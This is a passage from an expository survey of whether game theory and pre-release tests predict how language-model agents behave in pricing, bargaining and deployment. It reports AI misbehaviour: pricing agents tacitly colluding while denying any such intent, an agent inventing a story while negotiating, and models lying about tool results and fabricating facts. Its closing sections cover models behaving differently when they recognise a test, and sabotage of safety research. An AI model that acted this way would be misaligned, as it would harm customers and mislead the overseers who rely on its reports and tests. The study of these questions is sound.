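The four main models in that study were small or old by the time it appeared. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 1,535 invented dilemmas. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons without knowing what a rival state will do. In the scenarios structured as prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47% of the time. When the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose defection, the equilibrium action, 91% of the time on average.

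The arms-race story arguably adds a real reason to cooperate, because an arms race has victims who don't appear in the payoffs. A second comparison partly avoids this problem by keeping the story and adding numerical payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken (a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players), equilibrium choices rose by 7.7 percentage points and choices that were best for the two players together fell by 10.6. These jointly best choices fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models but hardly changed for Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o.

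Game theory therefore predicts these models' behavior best in the tests that least resemble real use. A tester who gave the purchasing agent only a table of payoffs might conclude that equilibrium describes the agent's behavior well, but in real use the agent would deal with suppliers who have names and histories and who explain their prices.

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a large effect of wording across 82 models. Each model voted for option A, which guaranteed its own survival, or option B, which was deadly unless about half of the voters also chose it. When the prompt stated that choosing A guarantees survival, 4.3% of answers were B. When the prompt instead began with what happens if each option gets a majority, 68.8% were B. The share of B answers rose by 100 percentage points for Mistral's models and 10 for DeepSeek's.

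The researchers call the two versions logically equivalent, which is nearly true, but the second prompt leaves the reader to infer that those who choose A survive. The models could answer only with a letter, so they could not write out that inference. Part of the effect may therefore come from misunderstanding the prompt and not from a change in how much weight the models gave to the group.

Some rewordings have little effect. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that describing an auction's payoffs as gains or losses had small and inconsistent effects, whereas explaining how the payoffs depend on the bids improved play substantially. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes GPT-5.1 as relatively robust to slight changes in language.

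### Changes that should make no difference

Some changes to a game's description carry no information that any player could use, even a fair-minded one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, compared these changes of form with changes of content in 12 open models, most of them small. Changes of form, such as listing the options in a different order or showing the history as prose instead of a table, significantly altered behavior in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes of content, such as giving the agent a selfish persona or labeling the options in moral terms, did so in 56 of 111. The models were therefore mostly sensitive to content, which may be reasonable. But the effect of a change in form could still be large, as when swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

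The order of the options seems to matter less for stronger models. In games where two players need to choose the same option, Cobben and colleagues found that shuffling the options lowered models' accuracy by 10.5 points on average, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves all the equilibria unchanged, so it is another useful test. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in which the goal was to minimize penalties, and multiplied the penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Across these factors, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. The models' cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions, so averaging across models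 would hide much of the effect.

The largest changes came at the low end of the scale. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". At larger scales, two of them showed the reverse pattern. People also respond to stakes, but usually less strongly and in a more consistent direction. A firm could accidentally make a similar change to the numbers by switching its price lists from dollars to thousands of dollars.

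Purchasing software often fills in a suggested quantity. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested how models respond to such defaults in a game where four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. In equilibrium each player takes about 18 tokens, but the group does best when each takes about 11.5. The researchers sometimes filled in 26, which is higher than both amounts, and varied one sentence of the prompt. The table gives the probability that each model took 26.

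| How the prompt presented the number 26 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, can be changed | 98% | 27% | 27% |
| Pre-filled, keep it or choose another | 92% | 88% | 90% |
| Shown by default, select any number | 97% | 50% | 0% |
| Suggested by the system | 100% | 38% | 90% |

GPT-5.4 would have seemed resistant to defaults in a test that used only the first sentence, and compliant in a test that used only the second. The researchers conclude that a model's susceptibility to defaults can't be measured apart from the prompt. This is better supported than their broader conclusion that wording matters more than which model is tested, which their data don't establish. GPT-5.1 followed the default under every wording, and with the wording held fixed, results still varied greatly between models and default values. The researchers also turned off the GPT models' reasoning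 to read the probabilities directly, so the same models might behave differently when they can reason first.

### A guardrail that seemed to work

The software around a model can mislead a tester as much as the wording can. In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) investigated such an error in their own simulated market, where one language model sold hotel stays to another. They were testing whether two marketplace rules would help. One blocked questions and answers about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other stopped sellers from forcing optional extras, such as breakfast or a view, into the basic package.

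In the first results, total welfare (the buyer's gain plus the seller's profit) rose with both rules in place for all three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested. But the two conditions also differed in how the seller made offers. Without the rules, the seller had to offer a single package, which the buyer could only accept or reject. With them, the seller listed a basic price and optional extras, and the software chose the best combination for the buyer. That would help buyers even without rules about information or bundling.

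Zhu and Chang reran the experiment with the same offer format and the same method of choosing in every condition.

| Model size | Welfare gain, original test | Welfare gain, same format for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Only the loss at 3 billion parameters was clearly different from zero.

They then took the four buyers who, with the largest model, had gained most from the rules, and ran each negotiation three more times per condition. The average gain fell from 229 to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34 to 109. Some decline was inevitable because they had picked these buyers for their extreme results. But the size of the decline shows that one conversation per buyer can establish little, even with the model set to vary its answers very little.

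A third check gave the sellers a stronger instruction to pursue profit. This should have raised profits, but they fell from 57.5 to 33.8. With only three buyers and two conversations each, the result doesn't show that such instructions generally lower profits, but it leaves no good evidence that the original prompt had made the sellers pursue profit. That is a failure of construct validity, because the test was supposed to show how the rules affect profit-seeking sellers.

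Finally, Zhu and Chang replaced the model with simple programs whose behavior they knew. One program always found the most profitable offer. It included every extra that was worth more to the buyer than it cost the seller, and charged the full value. Welfare was already as high as possible, so the rules could only redistribute or reduce it. Buyers gained 44.0 and sellers lost 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5. The second program forced wasteful extras on buyers. Under the rules, buyers again gained 44.0 but sellers lost only 25.3, so welfare rose by 18.7. A tester who looked only at the buyers' gains would have seen no difference between the two cases.

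Zhu and Chang call the original result invalid and the corrected one inconclusive, which seems right. The models were small and from an older family, and most of the simulated buyers had such poor alternatives that they would have accepted almost any deal. The programmed sellers are the part most worth copying, because a tester can derive exactly what should happen when a seller's type is known, and check the experiment against that before using it to learn about a model.

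### What a tester should vary

Before saying that a model has a disposition, a tester should vary at least the following.

- **Form.** Shuffle the order and labels of the options, and change the units and the layout. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a simulated shop that randomizes page layout, product attributes and promotional badges to see which of them affect an agent's purchases.
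- **Suggestions.** Remove any default value, then present it in several different wordings.
- **Story.** Draw descriptions at random from the kinds of situation the agent will meet, including different relationships with the other side, and test the language and persona it will use.
- **Payoffs.** Change them enough that the best choice changes.
- **Software.** Keep the offer format and decision rules identical across conditions, then repeat the whole test with a different format.
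- **Counterparts and repetitions.** Include programmed opponents whose behavior is known, and run each condition several times without counting the repetitions as new situations.

The change in payoffs is meant to detect models that are stable for a bad reason. GPT-3.5 looked more consistent than GPT-4 in the comparison of business meetings and friends, but only because it seldom cooperated in either. In one of Bin Tareaf's tests, a responder in the ultimatum game received 40 points for refusing an offer. Qwen3-8B still accepted every offer, even those of 10 points, as it had when refusing earned nothing.

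If the agent concedes too much under every story and format but stops when conceding becomes costly enough, the tester can reasonably call this a disposition of the model. If it concedes only to long-standing partners, the description of the disposition should mention the relationship. If it concedes only when the lower price is listed first, the manager can fix the problem by changing the form.

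## What has happened in markets where AI agents set prices or bargain?

Varying the prompts and payoffs shows how stable a model's behavior is across tests, but only market data can show whether the tests predict behavior in a market. Pricing is the best case to study because economists can compare derivations, simulations and market records. The market records come from German petrol stations, whose pricing software predates today's language models. The evidence on language models that set prices comes from simulations. For bargaining, the closest thing to a market is a one-week pilot among Anthropic's employees.

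### The prices that theory allows

Suppose two of the purchasing manager's suppliers sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period both suppliers set a price, and each of 100 customers buys from one of them or from neither. A lower price attracts more customers, but not all of them. Under the demand formula most researchers in this field use, both suppliers charge 1.47 in the single-period equilibrium, and each earns 22.3. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.8 from each. But if both suppliers charge 1.92, either can earn 41.2 for one period by cutting its price to about 1.66.

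Now suppose they meet indefinitely and play grim trigger, charging 1.47 forever after any undercutting. With patience d, the high price holds when

d ≥ (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

Even fairly impatient suppliers could therefore keep the monopoly price without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. With four suppliers the threshold rises to about 0.56. Competitive pricing is still an equilibrium, and by the folk theorem so is nearly every price in between, so the theory doesn't predict which price the manager should expect. Impatience, more suppliers, or suppliers that can't remember what their rivals charged would undermine high prices.

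### Simple algorithms that learned to keep prices high

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated this market with Q-learning, a method by which a program finds out through trial and error what pays best in each situation. The program keeps a table of values. Here the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, and there were 15 possible prices, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updates one entry:

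new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (profit + d · best value in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The program picks prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the price with the highest value. Nobody told the programs to collude, and they could not communicate.

Two such programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. When one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again, which is the punishment the theory requires. Without this response, the high prices could have meant that the programs had failed to discover how profitable undercutting is.

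The theory also did well at predicting when the programs would earn extra profits. When the researchers lowered d to 0.35, just under the threshold, the extra profit fell from over 80% to 16%. Programs with no memory of past prices earned only modest extra profits. The extra profit was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Contrary to the theory, extra profits rose slightly when d fell further. The researchers think this happened because d also affects how fast the programs learn.

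At one typical setting, the Q-learning programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which would take eight years for a seller that changed its price every five minutes. The usual objection is that this is too slow to matter. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise long before then, and that firms could train the programs in a simulation first. They tested a version of this by giving trained programs new partners. The extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. The programs had mostly learned to cooperate with one particular partner, so a regulator who tested them only in their original pairs would overestimate how well they collude with a new partner at first.

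Researchers also disagree about what the programs learn. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites work by den Boer and colleagues and by Abada and Lambin showing that prices can look collusive just because the programs explored too little. In Calvano and colleagues' main setting, about half of the pairs ended with each program playing an exact best reply to the other, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2%. Poor learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for those results, though it may explain others.

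### German petrol stations

Pricing software that learns from data became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect on margins, the difference between price and cost, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of the stations that bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

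Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, explain the method in a summary that is also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers tracked four markers for each station:

- how many times a day it changed its price
- how fast it responded to rivals' price changes
- how strongly it responded to crude oil prices
- how strongly it responded to local weather

A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest breaks in at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software reached the market.

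Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for instance because their local market is changing. The researchers therefore relied on differences in how widely each station's brand had adopted it, since headquarters may subsidize the software for reasons unrelated to any one station's neighborhood.

Adoption raised margins by about 15%. The increase appeared only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and they were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. The often-quoted figures of 9% and 28% are from a 2020 working paper by Assad and have been replaced by these later estimates.

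The German pattern fits the explanation that the software raised prices by making undercutting unprofitable. In that case, margins should rise only where every rival could retaliate quickly, whereas better demand forecasting should also have helped stations with no competitors. Repeated-game theory and the Q-learning simulations would lead one to expect the same pattern, but neither was a forecast in the strict sense, because the stations had adopted the software before Calvano and colleagues published.

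The simulations were less accurate about how much margins would rise. In Calvano and colleagues' market with two sellers, an extra profit of 85% corresponds to margins roughly 60% above the competitive level, compared with almost 40% in Germany. This comparison is very rough, since nobody knows how competitive the German stations were beforehand or how closely petrol demand follows the formula used in the simulations.

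After adoption, stations were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to respond to a price increase. The faster matching is partly built into the method, which used faster responses to rivals as one sign of adoption. The difference between cuts and increases is better evidence that stations were punishing rivals for cutting prices, because the definition of an adopter doesn't require that difference.

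It is less clear that the software *learned* to collude. The researchers could not observe which product each station used. Harrington (2024) reports that German stations widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. Neighboring stations may therefore have been running the same program, possibly with access to data from both, whereas the Q-learning programs shared only the prices they observed. Brown and MacKay also show that speed alone can raise prices, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*. A firm that always responds within minutes gives its rivals little reason to undercut it, even if nobody follows a collusive strategy. In their model this can happen when only one firm has the faster technology, which fits the German data poorly. When all firms have it, their model and tacit collusion both imply high prices, so the German margins could have come from either.

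Unlike the early simulations, the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) let people choose whether an algorithm set their prices. It found only limited evidence that the algorithm encouraged collusion, because participants kept overriding it and undercutting its prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The paper suggests treating this result as a lower bound on the algorithm's effect, since firms that expect such software to be profitable would adopt it more readily.

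*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) argues that learning algorithms can lower prices when sellers also bid against each other for advertising. This could happen if the algorithms learn to bid less, because cheaper advertising reduces the cost of each sale. A forecast based only on the pricing game could therefore get the direction of the price change wrong, even if it simulated that game perfectly.

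### Language models as price setters

The objection about slow learning doesn't apply to language models, because they are trained before they enter the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 in the same simulated market for only 300 periods. Each copy received the prices from the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The prompt instructed each copy to maximize long-run profit. The prompt did not describe demand for the product, suggest cooperating with the competitor, or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

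The researchers tried two endings to the opening instructions, both of which encouraged the model to explore different strategies. One also included a warning not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other a reminder that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both endings, but the profitability warning led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. A difference in knowledge doesn't explain the gap, because models with either prompt answered 20 times out of 20 that a lower price would sell more.

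The authors have since added tests of other prompts and of a newer model, GPT-5.2, in February 2026.

| Price setter | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| One-period equilibrium | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, reminded that low prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4, same reminder, told to prefer earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, warned not to undermine profitability | 1.79 | 27.2 |
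| One owner of both firms | 1.92 | 33.8 |

GPT-5.2 charged more than GPT-4 with the reminder about sales but earned slightly less. Two firms holding steady at 1.79 would earn about 32.5 each, so GPT-5.2's prices must have varied a good deal. Customers still paid more than under competition, but the firms gained less than they would have by holding the average price steady.

In theory, telling the model to prefer earlier profit should make collusion harder, but it made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the prompt didn't say how strong the preference should be. A firm that values next month's profit at 95% of this month's also prefers earlier profit, yet 0.95 is far above the threshold of 0.39. A better test would tell the model how much next month's profit is worth relative to this month's, using values above and below the threshold.

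Fish and colleagues also investigated why prices were high. They restarted simulations partway through and replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices, so such thoughts can cause high prices. Their effect in the original runs is less clear, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences there mentioned price wars. A statistical analysis of the prices showed that models tended to follow a competitor's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods, much as the Q-learning programs did.

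When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, it said no, so asking a model about its intentions would not have revealed any of this. Telling a model not to collude may also fail. Lee describes a 2026 simulation by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a prohibition in the prompt did not.

### When competitors use different models

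Two competing firms may well buy their pricing agents from different companies. Lee simulated markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current model from each of four developers with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured the following shares of the extra profit available to a monopoly:

- Claude Haiku 4.5: 79%
- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: 72%
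- DeepSeek Flash: 24%
- GPT-5 Nano: none

GPT-5 Nano cooperated least of the models in Affonso's games, but when it set prices, they drifted above the monopoly level. It failed to earn collusive profits only because those prices lost it customers. A tester who relied on the games might have predicted that it would undercut its competitors and drive prices down. That prediction would look right if judged by profit, even though it gets the direction of customer prices wrong.

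Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets with Gemini were more collusive than the single-model markets would suggest, because Gemini both opened and settled at the highest prices. Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude tended to lower its prices when its competitors did. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

Gemini gained less from the high prices than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once the market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. An old theory of price leadership predicts that the firm holding the price up will lose sales to the firms that follow. Fish and colleagues had found something similar when they paired GPT-4 agents that had different prompts. The agent whose prompt contained the warning about profitability charged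 more and earned less.

The theory correctly describes what happens to whichever firm leads, but it could not have identified Gemini as the leader. So a firm choosing a pricing agent would need to run an experiment to find out which role each model takes, and repeat it when a competitor changes models.

The agents in these simulations could communicate only through prices, but real agents may have other channels. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 simulation by the company Andon Labs in which language models colluded by communicating with each other. They also report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese resale platform Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, but they give no data on what happened to prices. Until someone collects such data, the German stations are useful evidence about what pricing software can do in general but a poor guide to how language models will behave.

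### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a field study of bargaining. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude buy and sell personal belongings on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled in the office's messaging system, and nobody could intervene or approve a deal.

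The company ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged actual goods based on the deals from only one market, and they did not know which one until they had completed a survey. It was one of the two Opus-only markets, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

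The comparison of a stronger model, Opus, with a weaker one, Haiku, comes from markets whose deals nobody carried out, although the people, their belongings and their wishes were real. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these differences mean an item would sell for about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, which is a lot given the median price of $12. In the most striking case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

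Bargaining theory would have predicted the same price whichever Claude models did the haggling. If a seller will take no less than $10 for a lamp and an equally patient buyer will pay up to $20, the price should be about $15.

Anthropic says its Project Deal result is similar to what earlier simulations in *The Automated but Risky Game* had found about model size. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract simulations, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Liang and Xu also found that a stronger model doesn't reliably win against another developer's model, and Project Deal tested only Claude. These results therefore don't show that the most capable agent on the market will always get the purchasing manager the best price.

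The estimates also have a weakness that Anthropic acknowledges. The company assigned models at random, but the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of its advantage came from searching rather than haggling. This distinction matters little to someone who only wants to know how much money an agent will make. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

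People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly fair, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. A company that judged its purchasing agent by staff satisfaction might never discover that it was overpaying.

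### Instructions about style

Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on prices. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the much higher asking prices those sellers had named in their interviews.

This fits bargaining theory quite well, since a tough manner doesn't change either side's limits, patience or alternatives. It also fits Zhu and Chang's small test of hotel sellers. Sellers given the stronger instruction to seek profit asked more questions about what the buyer could pay (0.83 per conversation versus 0.17) but didn't earn higher profits.

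Anthropic's data don't quite support its conclusion that the choice of model mattered much more than instructions did. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more, but the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of about $4. An effect as large as the $2.45 from using Opus is well within that range. Participants also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways.

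Other evidence suggests that prompts can matter a great deal. Liang and Xu cite a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that conducted more than 180,000 negotiations, and prompt strategy was a central influence on the results. Competitors trying to win probably wrote more detailed strategies than the employees in Project Deal, who had chatted with Claude for a few minutes. Researchers would have to assign instructions at random to establish how much they matter in a market like Project Deal.

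Some agents in the pilot also behaved in ways that neither theory nor the usual bargaining tests would have predicted. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home. In a supply negotiation, a made-up fact like that could cost more than a weak opening offer.

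The setting was also friendly, since the participants were volunteers who worked together and the stakes were small. A supplier trying to exploit the purchasing agent would be a harder test, and Anthropic warns that agents in a commercial market may face attempts to manipulate them.

### Larger simulated markets and deployed agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop on behalf of customers and service agents represent businesses. The agents can search for trading partners, exchange messages, propose orders and pay. All the customers, restaurants and contractors are invented.

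The best models came close to the highest possible benefit for customers, but only when the search tool worked perfectly. Results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, so responding quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality.

Bansal and colleagues measured a bias toward the first acceptable offer. A theorist who assumed that customers take the best offer whenever they can compare offers easily would have missed it. Once the bias is known, though, theory can help predict its effects. If buyers' agents choose the first acceptable offer, a business gains more from answering quickly than from improving its product or cutting its price, so we should expect businesses to compete on speed. A purchasing manager can check for the bias by testing whether the agent still picks the best supplier when that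 supplier's offer arrives last.

Some AI agents already negotiate in real markets. Besides Walmart's agents from Pactum, Liang and Xu list systems from Arkestro, Globality and Fairmarkit that manage procurement negotiations for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, and an agent called FishBargain that haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu. They cite no data on the prices these agents obtain. Without such data, nobody can calculate a transfer gap or a theory error for bargaining, though one can at least try for pricing.

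A large buyer could fill this gap fairly cheaply. It could randomly assign its small contracts to an agent or to its usual staff. Before each negotiation, it would record both sides' limits and alternatives, along with the prices predicted from the trial negotiations and from the bargaining formula. Within a few months it would know which forecast came closer to the prices it paid.

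## Do tests before release predict how a model behaves after release?

OpenAI has published both test rates and real-world rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often new models would do things like invent facts or harass someone, then counted how often they did after release. Nobody has yet published both rates for a bargaining agent.

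### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers start with conversations that users had with the previous model. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. Another language model grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven of these concern content, such as help with violence, and most of the others concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished work that isn't done. The researchers use the share of replies that show each kind of misbehavior to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model is released, the same grader checks a sample of its real conversations.

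The study uses about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. The researchers made forecasts for the first three models retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation after release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, 2026, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. The outcomes therefore couldn't have influenced the new forecasts.

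Game theory can't provide a forecast here, because there are no payoffs from which to derive how often a chatbot will invent a fact. Two simpler forecasts were used for comparison. One was that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one did. The other was calculated from the new model's failure rate on what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. This second forecast covers only nine of the content categories.

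### How large the errors were

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
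| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search.

Over the three releases, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehavior are hundreds of times more common than others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

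The simulation did not predict better than assuming no change. It came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but the registered test found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). The simulation's total squared error, the measure used earlier to compare theory with experiment, was about twice that of assuming no change, and three-quarters of the simulation's total came from the fabricated facts category.

The simulation's advantage was in predicting rates that changed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Nobody knows beforehand which rates will change, but a developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants a warning that something is about to get worse. Over all three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

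It also got the direction right for 12 of 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses by the Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where they recorded a failure rate of zero for every model and so could not show any change. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance (8 and 9 out of 14).

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, too large an error to blame on sampling luck. If the researchers replayed all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the real rate would have produced about 70 cases, but the forecast implies they found about three. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, which removed any mismatch in the model or the conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the test software and the real product, much as the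 offer format had misled Zhu and Chang in their hotel market. With a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Even a perfect simulation would have had to predict rates of misbehavior that kept changing after release. Within a single deployment, these rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting its instructions to the model.

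### What the replays left out

The study covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and only models that reason before answering. It excludes temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex, and all use through OpenAI's programming interface. A purchasing agent that a firm built on that interface would be outside the sample. None of the 20 categories concerns bargaining, or harm an agent does to third parties while carrying out a task.

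Each replay also stops after one reply. Simulating several turns did not clearly improve the researchers' forecasts for chat, but in a negotiation the supplier's next offer depends on the agent's reply. A firm could replay last year's negotiations up to the supplier's third offer and learn how often a new agent accepts it immediately. To learn the final price, the firm would also have to simulate the supplier.

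Agents that use tools raise a similar difficulty, because a new model may open a file or send a request that the old one never did, and the test has to supply a response. In a separate test with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work in Codex, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a judge model one real record and one simulated record and asked which was real. At first the judge chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the replays used the same model as the real records, the rates of misbehavior were also similar. The study includes forecasts of this kind for GPT-5.5 but doesn't report whether they were accurate.

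Outsiders can't see OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, which helps a firm comparing two vendors only a little.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

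Replaying real conversations is attractive partly because they don't look like tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, threatens external validity because the model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, just as people in experiments may when they know they are being watched.

We can work out how large the threat is. Let e₁ be how often an agent suspects a test during tests, and e₂ how often it does so in real use. Let m₁ be the rate of some behavior when the agent suspects a test, and m₀ the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings, the transfer gap is

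q − p = (e₁ − e₂)(m₁ − m₀)

Suppose a purchasing agent accepts bad prices 10% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 90% of trial negotiations and 5% of real ones, it will accept bad prices in 14% of trials and 48% of real negotiations. The gap disappears if the agent is equally suspicious in both settings, or if its suspicion doesn't affect what it does.

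Researchers estimate how often models suspect they are being tested in several ways, and the results differ widely. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behavior in real conversations with its behavior in hand-written tests of alignment, which is whether a model acts as its developers intend.

| Measure | Alignment tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls the record a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
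| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being evaluated | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone oversees or grades it | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

On all three measures, the replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The study made no other comparison with hand-written tests, so it shows that replays are more realistic but not that they predict misbehavior more accurately.

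The first measure is of the ability to recognize a test, which a model can have without thinking about whether it is being tested. The copy also recognized nearly all of the coding and mathematics tests, yet the researchers found no case in which GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated while taking them. The second measure is closer to e₁, but a model could suspect a test without writing that it does. Neither measures m₁ − m₀, the effect of the suspicion on behavior.

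Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they separated two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested, an unrealistic setting and an unusual task. They summarized tasks from records of their own staff's real work with the coding agent Claude Code, then had models carry out the same tasks in a simulation, with another model playing the user and the tools. They then showed models one real and one simulated record and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

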